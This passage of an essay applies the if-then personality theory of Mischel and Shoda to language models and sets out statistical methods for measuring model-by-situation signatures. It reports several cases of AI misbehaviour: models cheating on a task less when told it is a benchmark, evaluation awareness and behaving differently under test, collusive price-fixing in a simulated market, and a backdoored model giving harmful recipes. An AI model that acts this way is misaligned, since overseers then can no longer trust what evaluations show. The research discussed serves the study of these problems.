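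How much of a model's behavior comes from the Assistant is therefore an important question, which the paper leaves open. One extreme view is that the language model is an alien creature, a "shoggoth", that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. The opposite view is that the language model is like an operating system that runs the simulation and has no goals. In between, a fairly simple mechanism might choose among personas in a way that serves a goal none of them has.

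Their own observations point in both directions. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming file, with no sign of the Assistant. But they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that announced a coin flip, where heads meant a task the model usually prefers and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favored the preferred task across 50 variants of this test, while the same model before post-training was typically close to even.

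The words in the coin-flip test were the user's, not the Assistant's. Either the language model has preferences like the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits have carried over to the other characters the model simulates. In both cases, some of the pattern belongs to the model's weights more broadly, and a researcher who counted only what the Assistant says would miss it.

The theory also doesn't require the Assistant to be the same in every context. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona more strictly, as a stable profile of dispositions that an observer can recognize again. Partly from measurements inside models, they think the helpful assistant qualifies and an imitation of Charles Darwin probably doesn't. By that standard, the blunt editor would most likely be a role the assistant plays, and the instruction would go back to being part of the situation.

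### One conversation as the person

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists four things a chatbot's "I" might refer to: an entity of this kind, the underlying model, all the copies currently running, or only the copy serving the present user.

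Treating a conversation as the person still requires a more exact definition, because some products switch between models partway through. Chalmers counts the whole thread as one individual. Beckmann and Butlin count a new one after each switch, since the second model receives the transcript but none of the first model's internal state. They also consider whether an individual ends when its persona changes, in which case one conversation could contain several individuals.

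The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that a model's processing steps in a conversation are connected by little more than the transcript and the shared weights, and that the character who seems to persist is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model keeps intermediate results for each earlier token and uses them at every later step. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, they count 64,000 such links when the model predicts what follows the 101st token. The connection therefore looks substantial, but counting links doesn't establish whether it is the kind that makes an individual.

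Treating a conversation as the person is convenient for studying signatures, because a researcher can save the conversation and continue it from the same point with many different messages. But most conversations are short, and it is strange to call a pattern a personality if it lasts only an afternoon.

### Traits relative to a set of inputs

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines traits using only a model's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't have to settle which of these candidates is the real individual. The definition starts with a distribution of inputs, d, such as a set of questions, and a measure, m, that turns a batch of questions and answers into a score, such as the percentage of truthful answers. A trait is a particular score, and a model has it consistently to the extent that scores from repeated batches stay close to that value,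 as measured by the mean squared deviation. A character is a collection of traits.

In one study, for example, researchers asked models 100 yes-or-no questions about LGBTQ people and sexuality, then repeated this 100 times. GPT-4 expressed the least anti-LGBTQ sentiment and varied least from batch to batch, while GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were both more negative and less consistent. The result holds for those questions, with answers restricted to "yes" or "no". The same model could have a different trait if the questions or the answer format changed.

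This suits the idea of an if-then signature because it makes the situations part of the description, but a single d still averages over them. On an even mix of poems and business plans, the blunt editor and an editor with the reverse pattern would both score 75%, and both could be very consistent by Ward and colleagues' measure. To tell the two editors apart, a researcher would need to use a separate distribution for each kind of situation and compare the resulting profiles.

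Ward and colleagues also call a trait stationary if its distribution stays the same as the conversation goes on, and reflective if it mirrors the behavior already in the conversation. They tested for these properties by inserting answers that the model had not chosen into the transcript. GPT-4 was about equally harmless whether the earlier answers were harmful or not, but an older model, davinci, became more harmful after harmful answers. A long series of false answers made GPT-4 less truthful but had no such effect on the other models. Ward and colleagues suspect that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern.

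These definitions help a researcher decide what to count as the person. If a trait is stationary, the researcher can ignore h and attribute the trait to the weights, perhaps together with the system prompt. If it is reflective, the conversation so far is shaping the behavior, so it is more natural to treat that conversation as part of the person.

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the traits of language models as "input-driven and distributed". They found that models' scores on personality questionnaires varied more between sittings than people's did, and that rewording the items changed the models' answers. These findings are evidence against fixed traits but, as with Newcomb's campers, not against a stable if-then pattern.

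### What could stand in for construal

In CAPS, a person's behavior depends heavily on how they encode a situation, as with the teenager and the spilled milk. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, offer a preliminary counterpart for language models, using three ideas from linguistics. A frame determines the criteria for a judgment, salience determines which information stands out, and construal determines what kind of task the input seems to pose.

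In these experiments, the model and the example stayed fixed and only the instructions changed. In one, the model judged a claim from the same evidence sentences each time, but was told either to give a plain verdict, to give the evidence first, or to pay special attention to whatever supported or contradicted the claim. In another, it answered questions that required combining several facts, and the prompt framed the task as direct answering, as a comparison or as a search for a connecting link. Across the experiments, which used three fairly small models, the prompts changed the models' judgments, their choice of evidence and how well their answers matched the facts they cited.

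However, the experimenters supplied the readings themselves, whereas the teenager interprets the milk as teasing without being told to. To find a model's own construal, a researcher would have to give several models the same ambiguous prompt and see how each one interprets it. If one model regularly treated "Is this really your best work?" as an insult and another treated it as a request for revision, that would be much closer to what Mischel and Shoda had in mind.

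### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The same weights can run many conversations at once, whereas a child can be in only one place at a time. Beckmann and Butlin note that hardware doesn't neatly separate these conversations either, since one chip may process several together, while successive messages in one conversation may go to New York, Texas and California. So 100 answers to one prompt are more like 100 identical children on the same morning than 100 days in one child's life. Fixed weights would also give the same distribution of answers next week, so stability over time means less than it does for a child.

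People also help to choose their situations. A child who dislikes being teased can avoid certain children, and a commuter can leave home earlier to miss the traffic. A chatbot answers whatever messages it receives. Its replies can affect the user's next message, but it can't start a conversation with someone else. This is partly a benefit for research, because anyone with access to two models can give them exactly the same situations, whereas Bauditz and colleagues had to work hard to give people similar ones. But a chatbot lacks the part of personality that consists of seeking some situations and avoiding others.

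A model's state also differs from a person's. A boy may bring a bad mood from breakfast to the playground, and no observer can read it off a transcript. In an ordinary chat model, almost everything that carries over is in the context or can be recomputed from it. Beckmann and Butlin point out that when a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the internal state from the text, with nearly identical results. If the operator deletes the text, the state that depended on it is lost too. An operator can also insert things that never happened, as Ward and colleagues did with invented answers, and the model has no separate memory to check them against.

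Affect is the CAPS unit with the least certain counterpart in a language model. Marks and colleagues report that Claude models express distress at repeated requests for harmful content and joy after solving difficult technical problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed worse when it did. Marks and colleagues think such language probably appears because the model predicts what a human in the Assistant's position would express.

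In CAPS, Mischel and Shoda describe affects by their relations to other units, so an internal state that reliably made a model more cautious or more careless might play the role of an affect whether or not the model felt anything. The Pokémon case hints at such a state, but the poor play could equally have caused the panic. Developers can also train models to express more emotion or none, so emotional language is weak evidence of such a state. Researchers have not yet agreed on a counterpart of affect in models.

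Some of these differences are smaller for agents, which are models that act over many steps using tools and may keep notes between sessions. An agent's actions partly determine what it encounters next. Marks and colleagues mention coding assistants that search a program for the information they need. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 conspired with other sellers to fix prices, which changed the market it then faced. Notes can also carry information from one session to the next, so two agents with the same weights can build up different histories and begin to behave differently.

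An agent's stored notes usually reach the model as part of its context, so the person could also be defined as the weights plus everything the agent has stored. An operator can quickly copy or rewrite a person defined this way. Memory is less helpful for identifying affect, because a note describing the agent as frustrated yesterday is no better evidence of an emotion than the same words in a chat.

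## Measuring a model's if-then signature

Most of the method for measuring a signature in a language model comes from the camp study. A researcher picks one kind of behavior, records how often several models show it in several situations, and checks whether each model departs from the norm in the same way in a second set of observations. Some of this is easier than it was at the camp because a researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, but that also makes it easy to find a convincing signature where none exists.

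### Choosing the behavior and the situations

The behavior should be something the model does, because a model's description of itself can be misleading. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026), in *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, compared self-descriptions with behavior in 25 models. They turned statements from standard personality questionnaires, such as "I am quick to express an opinion", into realistic scenarios with two possible courses of action. Each model responded freely to the scenario, and another model judged which course the response favored. Models often rated themselves low on impulsiveness but leaned toward the impulsive option in the scenarios.

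Suppose the behavior is giving way, meaning the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The next step is to choose situations. Wang and colleagues, who suggested applying the if-then framework to language models, proposed varying the type of task and the model's role. These are like the camp's woodworking hour, since users can object in many different ways during the same task. Whether the model gives way is more likely to depend on the objection itself. The user might claim to be an expert, get angry, politely ask whether the model is sure, or offer a bad argument.

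The researcher can't know in advance whether a model responds to these features. The camp researchers got their candidates by asking children and staff, and conversation logs could suggest candidates here. A pilot study can then hold the factual question fixed, change one feature of the objection at a time, and see whether the model gives way more or less often. The main study should use new prompts, because researchers will tend to keep the features that had striking effects in the pilot, and some of those effects will come from an odd choice of words.

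### Writing prompts and collecting answers

Each situation needs several prompts that share the relevant feature but otherwise differ. With 20 prompts per situation, the researcher would assign 10 to each half of the study before collecting any answers. The two halves should not share wording or factual questions, because a model's reaction to one phrase would then appear in both halves and look like a reaction to the situation.

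A new wording can't always be easily distinguished from a new situation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires variants to measure the same thing, so features such as the task and the answer format must stay constant. Under this requirement, "I'm a chemist" and "I teach chemistry" would count as two wordings of a claim to expertise, but "I'm a chemist and I'm sick of this" would not be a third, because it adds anger. Wordings can also be too similar, since two prompts that differ only by a comma are hardly separate observations.

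Every answer should also come from a fresh conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) includes a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them. Several models almost never changed their answers under pressure if they had filled in a personality questionnaire earlier in the same session, but they changed 75 to 100% of their answers when the questionnaire and the test were in separate sessions. The reversal was nearly complete for three of these models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1.

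Both halves should come from the same period, because companies update the models they offer. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in April 2026 and again in June with reworded instructions. They found that much of each model's profile stayed the same but some scores shifted. They acknowledge that changes to the models between April and June may have caused some of the shift.

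### Scoring the answers

The scorer is often another language model, called a judge, and the choice of judge can greatly affect the results. Messing had three judges rate 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreement about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%.

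A judge that is equally harsh on every model barely affects a signature, because comparing the models cancels out the harshness. A judge that misreads one model in one situation is a bigger problem. Suppose a model always apologizes to angry users but sticks to its answer, and the judge mistakes the apology for giving way. The mistake would recur in both halves of the data and look like a real signature. Using a different judge for each half would help, unless both judges make the same mistake.

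A study also needs a rule for handling refusals and unusable answers. Shao and colleagues tried each question up to five times and kept the first valid answer, but 13.32% of the questions remained unanswered. The share was 37.81% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and only 1.94% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Retrying makes sense for filling in a questionnaire, but in a study of signatures it would hide any refusals that came before the valid answer. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) treats a model's variability on a question as undefined, rather than zero, when fewer than two valid answers exist. This is a useful precaution because it keeps a model that always refuses from being counted as perfectly consistent.

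### Comparing two halves

The researcher now has a rate of giving way for each model in each situation and half. As at the camp, the next step is to standardize these rates within each situation. For model m in situation s,

zₘₛ = (xₘₛ − x̄ₛ) / SDₛ

where xₘₛ is the model's rate, and x̄ₛ and SDₛ are the mean and standard deviation across the comparison models. A score of 2.0 means two standard deviations above the norm for those models, so the choice of comparison models affects the result. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly overlapping profiles, so a Claude model might look ordinary among its relatives and distinctive among models from other companies.

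Here are invented scores for two models:

| | Claims expertise | Gets angry | Asks politely | Argues badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, first half | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| Model A, second half | 1.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.2 | 0.10 |
| Model B, first half | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| Model B, second half | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.10 |

Profile stability is the correlation between a model's two rows. To calculate it, subtract each row's average from its scores, multiply the results situation by situation, and add up the products. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two rows' sums of squares. For Model A,

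r = 4.4 / √(5.25 × 3.98) ≈ .96

and for Model B,

r = −0.2 / √(5.25 × 2.06) ≈ −.06

Only Model A has a signature, even though the models have identical averages in each half. It gives way unusually often to people who claim expertise and unusually rarely to people with bad arguments, and this pattern holds when the wording changes. Model B showed the same pattern in the first half but not in the second. A researcher who looked only at averages would think the models were equally inclined to give way.

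Four situations are too few for a real study. With four points, a correlation must exceed .95 to be significant at the 5% level, so Model A's correlation is only just significant. With 30 situations, a correlation of about .36 would be enough.

A single number also doesn't reveal where a profile failed to repeat. Asendorpf (1990), in *The Measurement of Individual Consistency*, showed that a correlation across a group is the average of a simple coefficient for each individual,

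I = 1 − (z₁ − z₂)² / 2

where z₁ and z₂ are the individual's two standardized scores. It equals 1 when the scores match and has no lower limit. In the table, every value for Model A is at least .92. The values for Model B are −2.1, .88, .40 and .96, so most of its instability comes from claims of expertise. Perhaps the first set of prompts contained a phrase that affected Model B strongly, and a researcher could go back and look for it.

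Asendorpf mainly wanted to warn psychologists against assuming that a group's correlation describes each of its members. The same warning applies to the mean profile stability of a group of models, which could be positive because a few models are very stable and the rest are not stable at all.

A signature must also distinguish a model from other models. One test matches each model's profile from the first half to the closest profile in the second. In the example, this would identify Model A correctly but mistake Model B for Model A. Shao and colleagues ran a similar test on their nine models, where guessing would succeed 11% of the time. A classifier identified models from repeated runs with about 84% accuracy, using both their answers and the questions they left unanswered. When trained on answers in one language and tested on the other, it was still 73 to 78% accurate. The second result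 is more impressive because the repeated runs used the same wording. However, the profiles covered personality dimensions, not situations, so the results show that models are recognizable but not that they have if-then patterns.

### Where the signature lies in the variance

The same analysis can be written as a sum. If yₘₛ is the score of model m in situation s, then

yₘₛ = μ + αₘ + βₛ + (αβ)ₘₛ + eₘₛ

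Here μ is the grand mean, αₘ is the model's average minus the grand mean, βₛ is the situation's average minus the grand mean, and eₘₛ is error. The remaining term, (αβ)ₘₛ, is the interaction between model and situation. Its estimate is the model's score in the situation, minus the model's average, minus the situation's average, plus the grand mean.

An experiment on two Anthropic models provides real numbers. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. In some runs the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The rates of cheating were:

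| | Without the line | With the line | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 20.5% |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 55% |
| Average | 45.5% | 30% | 37.75% |

Without the line, the interaction for Fable 5.2 is 34 − 20.5 − 45.5 + 37.75 = 5.75 percentage points. With the line, it is −5.75. The interaction reflects how much more Fable 5.2 changes than Fable 5.1, apart from the facts that Fable 5.2 cheats less overall and that both models cheat less when the line is present. This isn't yet a signature, because the experiment used only one line and one task, and peralice describes the work as very tentative. The same pattern would have to appear in a second set of tasks with different ways of announcing a benchmark.

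As with the camp data, standardizing the scores and correlating the halves removes μ, βₛ and αₘ. Two terms remain, and only the interaction is the same in both halves, so it makes the correlation positive.

This arithmetic comes from research on test reliability. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* explains that the columns in that research are test items instead of situations, and the interaction counts as measurement error. In the 1960s, Norman Endler and J. McVicker Hunt applied the method to situations. Across 22 samples, interactions accounted for 17% of the variance in people's anxiety, compared with 8% for differences between people and 7% for differences between situations.

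### Why repeating a prompt isn't enough

The error term has at least two parts. One is sampling noise, the randomness in how a model produces an answer. The other is a model's particular reaction to a wording, which recurs every time the researcher uses that wording. Messing's full statistical model includes both, along with terms for the temperature setting and the judge.

Suppose each half has k wordings per situation and the researcher samples n answers to each. If the halves use different wordings, profile stability should be roughly

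r ≈ V_S / (V_S + V_W/k + V_N/(kn))

where V_S is the variance of the model-by-situation interaction, V_W is the variance of models' reactions to particular wordings, and V_N is the variance of sampling noise. Increasing n shrinks only the last term. If both halves use the same single wording, V_W also moves into the top of the fraction, because the reaction to that wording is now common to both.

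To see how much this matters, let V_S be 1, V_W be 3 and V_N be 10. Each of the following designs collects 100 answers per situation in each half:

| Wordings per situation in each half | Answers per wording | Expected stability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the same in both halves | 100 | .98 |
| 1, different in each half | 100 | .24 |
| 10, different in each half | 10 | .71 |
| 100, different in each half | 1 | .88 |

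The first design's high score of .98 shows only that 100 answers are enough to average out chance variation. A model with no interaction would score about .97. With a fixed budget, asking many different questions once each is usually better than asking one question many times.

Messing found the same thing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spreading the same number of calls over more questions and wordings. The questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score, and the wording of the instructions accounted for only 2.7%. This is a good reason to change the factual questions between halves as well as the phrasing.

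The amount of sampling noise depends on the behavior. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), it accounted for about 11% of the variance in originality but 34% of the variance in fluency. Researchers therefore need to measure it separately from the effect of wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* does this by sampling 10 answers to one wording, then testing 30 wordings at temperature zero. A study that samples only one answer to each wording can't separate sampling noise from the effect of wording, so *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound when answers are random.

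### The trait-state formula

Psychologists often write behavior as a trait, a state and an error. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, start from a version of this,

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where τ is a person's stable level, s(X) is a response to the situation X, and ε is noise. If s is the same for everyone, the formula has no interaction, and therefore no room for a signature. Everyone would rise and fall together around their own level. Harry and Feng fix this by adding an identity that the situation brings out in a particular person, such as parent or employee.

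A language model can have a signature without this extra term. Two models' weights can respond differently to the same situation, so s can differ between models. Harry and Feng allow for this when they say that a simulated person with a fixed written profile can still react to context. They argue that such a profile can't reproduce how one real person deviates from others of the same type, unless that information has leaked into it. Researchers who want to describe a model don't face this problem, because they aren't trying to imitate a real person.

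Their paper also explains why the share of variance between individuals doesn't measure signatures. In data on 1,667 Reddit users, each with three posts in different forums, only about 1% of the variance in personality scores lay between people. The other 99% could have come from forums that affect everyone alike, from each person's own pattern, or from noise. The last two can't be told apart because nobody was observed in the same forum twice. Likewise, the averages of Models A and B don't differ in either half, whether or not the models have signatures.

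Harry and Feng therefore also calculate the interaction that remains after removing the averages for persons and contexts. This interaction equals (αβ)ₘₛ plus error, so finding out how much of it is stable still requires a second measurement.

### When no other model shows the behavior

Standardization fails when the comparison models all behave identically. If none of them gives a harmful answer in some situation, their standard deviation is zero, and the formula for z divides by zero. This is typical for a backdoor, a hidden cue and response that someone has deliberately trained into a model, because the comparison models were not trained to react to the cue. Mischel and Shoda report the same problem at the camp with physical aggression after an adult's praise.

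Including the unusual model in the comparison group makes the division possible but doesn't solve the problem. If one model out of N has a rate above zero and the rest have a rate of exactly zero, its standardized score is always

z = (N − 1) / √N

With 10 models, that is 2.85, whether the unusual model gives harmful answers 1% of the time or 100% of the time.

The correlation between halves has a similar weakness. Suppose a model's raw rates across four situations are 0, 0, 0 and 9% in one half, and 0, 0, 0 and 2% in the other. The halves correlate at exactly 1, although the only nonzero rate has fallen by more than three quarters. If the behavior never appears, the correlation is undefined. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in accuracy tests, where a model that gets a question wrong under every wording has no variance and so appears stable.

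In such cases it is better to report the raw conditional rates, which don't require dividing by a standard deviation. For the GPT-4o finetuned on poisonous fish recipes, these were 8.7% for the bored user on a fishing trip and 0% for the matched question. A full report would give the same two rates for the original GPT-4o, along with the number of answers behind each rate and its confidence interval. It would also include the same comparison on new prompts about fishing. The pattern is stable if the rate rises again on the new prompts, and distinctive if it doesn't rise in the original model.

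### Conditions the prompts never meet

A researcher can measure these rates only after thinking of fishing. If a condition occurs in a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a condition occurs on average once in 1,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 37% chance of missing it. A tester would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%.

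Sampling the same prompts repeatedly doesn't help here. A tester who collects 100 answers to each of eight prompts has tried only eight situations, so the chance of missing the condition is still over 99%, compared with 45% for 800 different prompts.

A prompt that meets the condition may still get a harmless answer. If a prompt meets the condition with probability p, and the model then answers harmfully with probability q, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in n prompts, with one answer each, is (1 − pq)ⁿ. For example, if fishing comes up in one prompt in 1,000 and the model answers those prompts harmfully 8.7% of the time, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 92% chance of finding no harmful answers.

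These figures also assume that the prompts are a random sample of what users will send. Prompts that one person writes in an afternoon tend to resemble each other, and a secret password might never appear in an ordinary prompt. Random testing has practically no chance of finding the password, so some researchers look for signs of it inside the model.

### When the model recognizes the test

Test prompts can also be unrepresentative because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. If that recognition changes what the model does, then "this looks like a test" is itself a condition, and it may be present in every situation and in both halves. The profile could then be stable but describe only how the model behaves when tested.

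Current models often recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 43% of transcripts as cases where the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models rose within a few months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones. The true rates may be higher. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) summarizes Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, which concedes that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

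None of these figures measures how much behavior changes or in which direction, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting this about Mythos 5.2. The usual worry is that models behave better when they think someone is checking. Fable 5.2 fits this pattern, since the line about a benchmark cut its cheating from 34% to 7%.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that found the opposite. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones.

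The models' success seemed to depend heavily on how they interpreted the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly took it to be about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it to be about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. This looks a lot like encoding in Mischel and Shoda's theory, where people can interpret the same spilled milk as an accident or an insult. Two models could therefore get different profiles from the same test because they misunderstood it differently.

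A researcher can also vary how much a prompt resembles a test. The same request might appear once explicitly announced as a test, as in peralice's experiment, and once in a form taken from real use. The second version is hard to get right. Hsu and Arnesen matched their test cases to real ones only approximately, and OpenAI warns that a model can recognize even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. More capable models are better at noticing such inconsistencies, so later models may recognize a test in prompts that seemed realistic to earlier ones.

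## How ordinary prompts change behavior, and how far the pattern is the model's own

Most prompts contain no password or cue from a model's finetuning, but small changes to them can still change what the model does. For example, an operator might ask for an emotional tone, or a user might mention a divorce before asking for advice. To find a signature in such changes, researchers need to test several models in the same situations and use a second set of prompts. Few have designed their studies to do this, so working out what each one measured takes some care.

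### Five models with five personas

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, measured traits such as kindness by having language models judge each other. A judge sees two models' answers to the same question, usually one from Reddit, along with a list of criteria. It picks the better answer or declares a tie, without knowing which models wrote them. A statistical model turns these choices into numbers Tᵢⱼ, which express how much judge i trusts model j, and the final score of model j is

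tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢ Tᵢⱼ

Because the scores appear on both sides, the judgments of high-scoring models get more weight. This assumes that kind models judge kindness better, which seems plausible but might not hold for every trait.

Chang and colleagues tested whether models have tendencies that persist across prompts. They gave five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3) five personas each (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and scored all 25 combinations for kindness. They attribute 79% of the variance in the scores to the persona and 21% to the model, and conclude that models do have such tendencies.

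These shares already add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the interaction. The derivation in the appendix explains why. It splits the variance of a score T into two parts,

Var(T) = E[Var(T | m)] + Var[E(T | m)]

where m is the model. The second part is the variance of the models' averages, which is the 21%. The first part is how much each model's score varies from persona to persona, averaged over the models. Chang and colleagues credit all of this to the persona, but it also includes any tendency of a persona to affect one model differently from another.

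Two invented cases show how much this can hide:

| | Persona 1 | Persona 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, Model A | 4 | 8 |
| Case 1, Model B | 2 | 6 |
| Case 2, Model A | 4 | 8 |
| Case 2, Model B | 6 | 2 |

The formula attributes 80% to the persona and 20% to the model in both cases. In the first case, Persona 2 makes both models four points kinder, so there is no interaction. In the second, Persona 2 makes Model A kinder and Model B less kind by the same amount, so the two personas have the same average and the entire 80% is interaction. If the researchers had grouped the scores by persona first, the same formula would have attributed 100% to the model in the second case.

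On its own, the 21% is also fairly weak evidence of a general disposition, because chance could produce nearly as much. If each of the 25 combinations had its own unrelated score, with no general tendency for any model to be kind, the models' averages would still differ by luck. Those differences would account for (5 − 1)/(25 − 1), or about 17%, of the variance on average.

A smaller test in the same paper tells us more about the interaction. Chang and colleagues scored the five models, without personas, on questions from three sources: Reddit, a set of real messages to chatbots called OpenAssistant, and a set of moral dilemmas written by a language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all three. Grok 4 was fourth on the Reddit questions, with a score of 1468, but second on OpenAssistant, with 1559. GPT-4.1 went the other way, from third to last. Splitting these 15 scores by the method in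 the previous section gives about 71% of the variance to the models' averages and 29% to the interaction, including error. (The sources themselves get almost nothing, because the scores only rank models against one another.)

Grok 4's pattern could be the start of a signature. But "a question from Reddit" is only a nominal situation, and nobody has checked whether the pattern recurs with new questions from each source.

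Chang and colleagues also compared prompting a model with a persona to finetuning it on one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 1426 on a measure of lovingness. A prompt describing a loving character raised this to 1579, and finetuning on the same description raised it to 1573. A user who saw only the answers would have trouble telling the prompted model from the finetuned one.

### One personality prompt in several settings

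A researcher can also hold the personality prompt fixed and change the setting. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) told an agent that it was high or low in one of the Big Five traits, for example that it was "energetic, sociable, talkative, and enthusiastic". The agent then talked to a second agent, which had no personality prompt, in four settings. It answered casual questions, comforted someone who had failed an exam, and demanded a refund from a seller who wanted it to remove a bad review. In the fourth setting, the two agents started from opposite rankings of five artworks and had to agree on the order in which to rescue them from a fire.

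For the refund and the artworks, Han and colleagues report how often the agents reached an agreement:

| Trait in the prompt | Refund, high | Refund, low | Artworks, high | Artworks, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

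The setting had by far the largest effect, since hardly any agents agreed about the refund. The effect of neuroticism also seems to depend on the setting. The highly neurotic agent never reached an agreement about the refund, and for most of the conversation it gave up less than 10% of the money. With the artworks, it agreed in 90% of cases, three times as often as the calm agent. A person who behaved like this might be stubborn in a quarrel and anxious to settle when working with a partner.

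Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests small samples of about 10 conversations per cell. If so, the gap between 90% and 30% would be significant at the 5% level, but the gap between 80% and 40% for extraversion wouldn't be, and the differences in the refund dispute would amount to only one or two conversations.

Whether researchers find an interaction also depends on what they measure. In all four settings, the agreeable agents scored 10.3 or 10.4 on a count of positive emotion words and the disagreeable agents scored 4.6 or 4.7, so by this measure the prompt had about the same effect everywhere. When a language model rated the agents' personalities instead, the high and low versions differed most over the casual questions and the artworks, and less in the refund dispute and the comforting conversation. The prompt seems to have affected the agents' word choice more consistently than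 their conduct.

Han and colleagues interpret the changes as adaptation to the setting rather than inconsistency. They draw on Whole Trait Theory, in which a trait is a distribution of momentary states with a stable average. The changes make sense given the social goals of each setting. But an agent can adapt sensibly without having a pattern of its own, because most people, and perhaps most models, are less accommodating in a dispute than in a joint task.

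Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment of this kind on one model, GPT-5.2. They combined six personality prompts (one for each Big Five trait and one that specified none) with three roles (chat partner, electronics salesperson and customer) and three styles of expression (emotional, rational and unspecified). They ran 20 conversations for each of the 54 combinations in both English and Japanese, or 1,080 in each language. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the traits that GPT-5.2 expressed.

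The following figures are estimates of how much of the variance in each rating the personality prompt, the role and their interaction account for, when the style is unspecified:

| Trait rated | Personality prompt | Role | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .254 | .424 | .122 |
| Conscientiousness | .134 | .171 | .200 |
| Extraversion | .291 | .245 | .000 |
| Agreeableness | .053 | .077 | .019 |
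| Neuroticism | .926 | .031 | .009 |

Openness depended more on the role than on whether the prompt asked for openness. Even with no personality prompt, GPT-5.2 came across as more open when chatting and more conscientious in the shop. For conscientiousness, the interaction between role and prompt was the largest effect. Extraversion showed no interaction, so the effects of role and prompt added together. The neuroticism prompt outweighed every other factor. In casual chat it produced the maximum rating in every style, so style could have no visible effect.

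The style of expression could have a larger effect than the personality prompt. In casual chat, style explained 63.8% of the variance in conscientiousness, while the prompt that asked for conscientiousness explained 6.5%. An emotional style made the conscientious chat partner seem less conscientious, but it had no such effect on the conscientious salesperson or customer.

The interaction of .200 is what Mischel and Shoda would look for if the person is the weights plus the personality prompt. If the person is only the weights, the prompt is part of the situation, and the interactions are between different parts of the situation. In that case, without a second model to compare, Nagao and colleagues can't tell whether GPT-5.2 reacts to the combination in its own way or as any model would.

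The Japanese conversations provide a partial check on whether the results depend on the English wording. Across the 54 combinations, the English and Japanese ratings typically differed by 0.30 to 0.50 points on a five-point scale, depending on the trait. Two judges rating the same English conversations differed by a similar amount, 0.28 to 0.57 points. So most of the pattern also appeared in Japanese, although an emotional chat partner seemed clearly more neurotic in English.

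### Reordered and reworded questions

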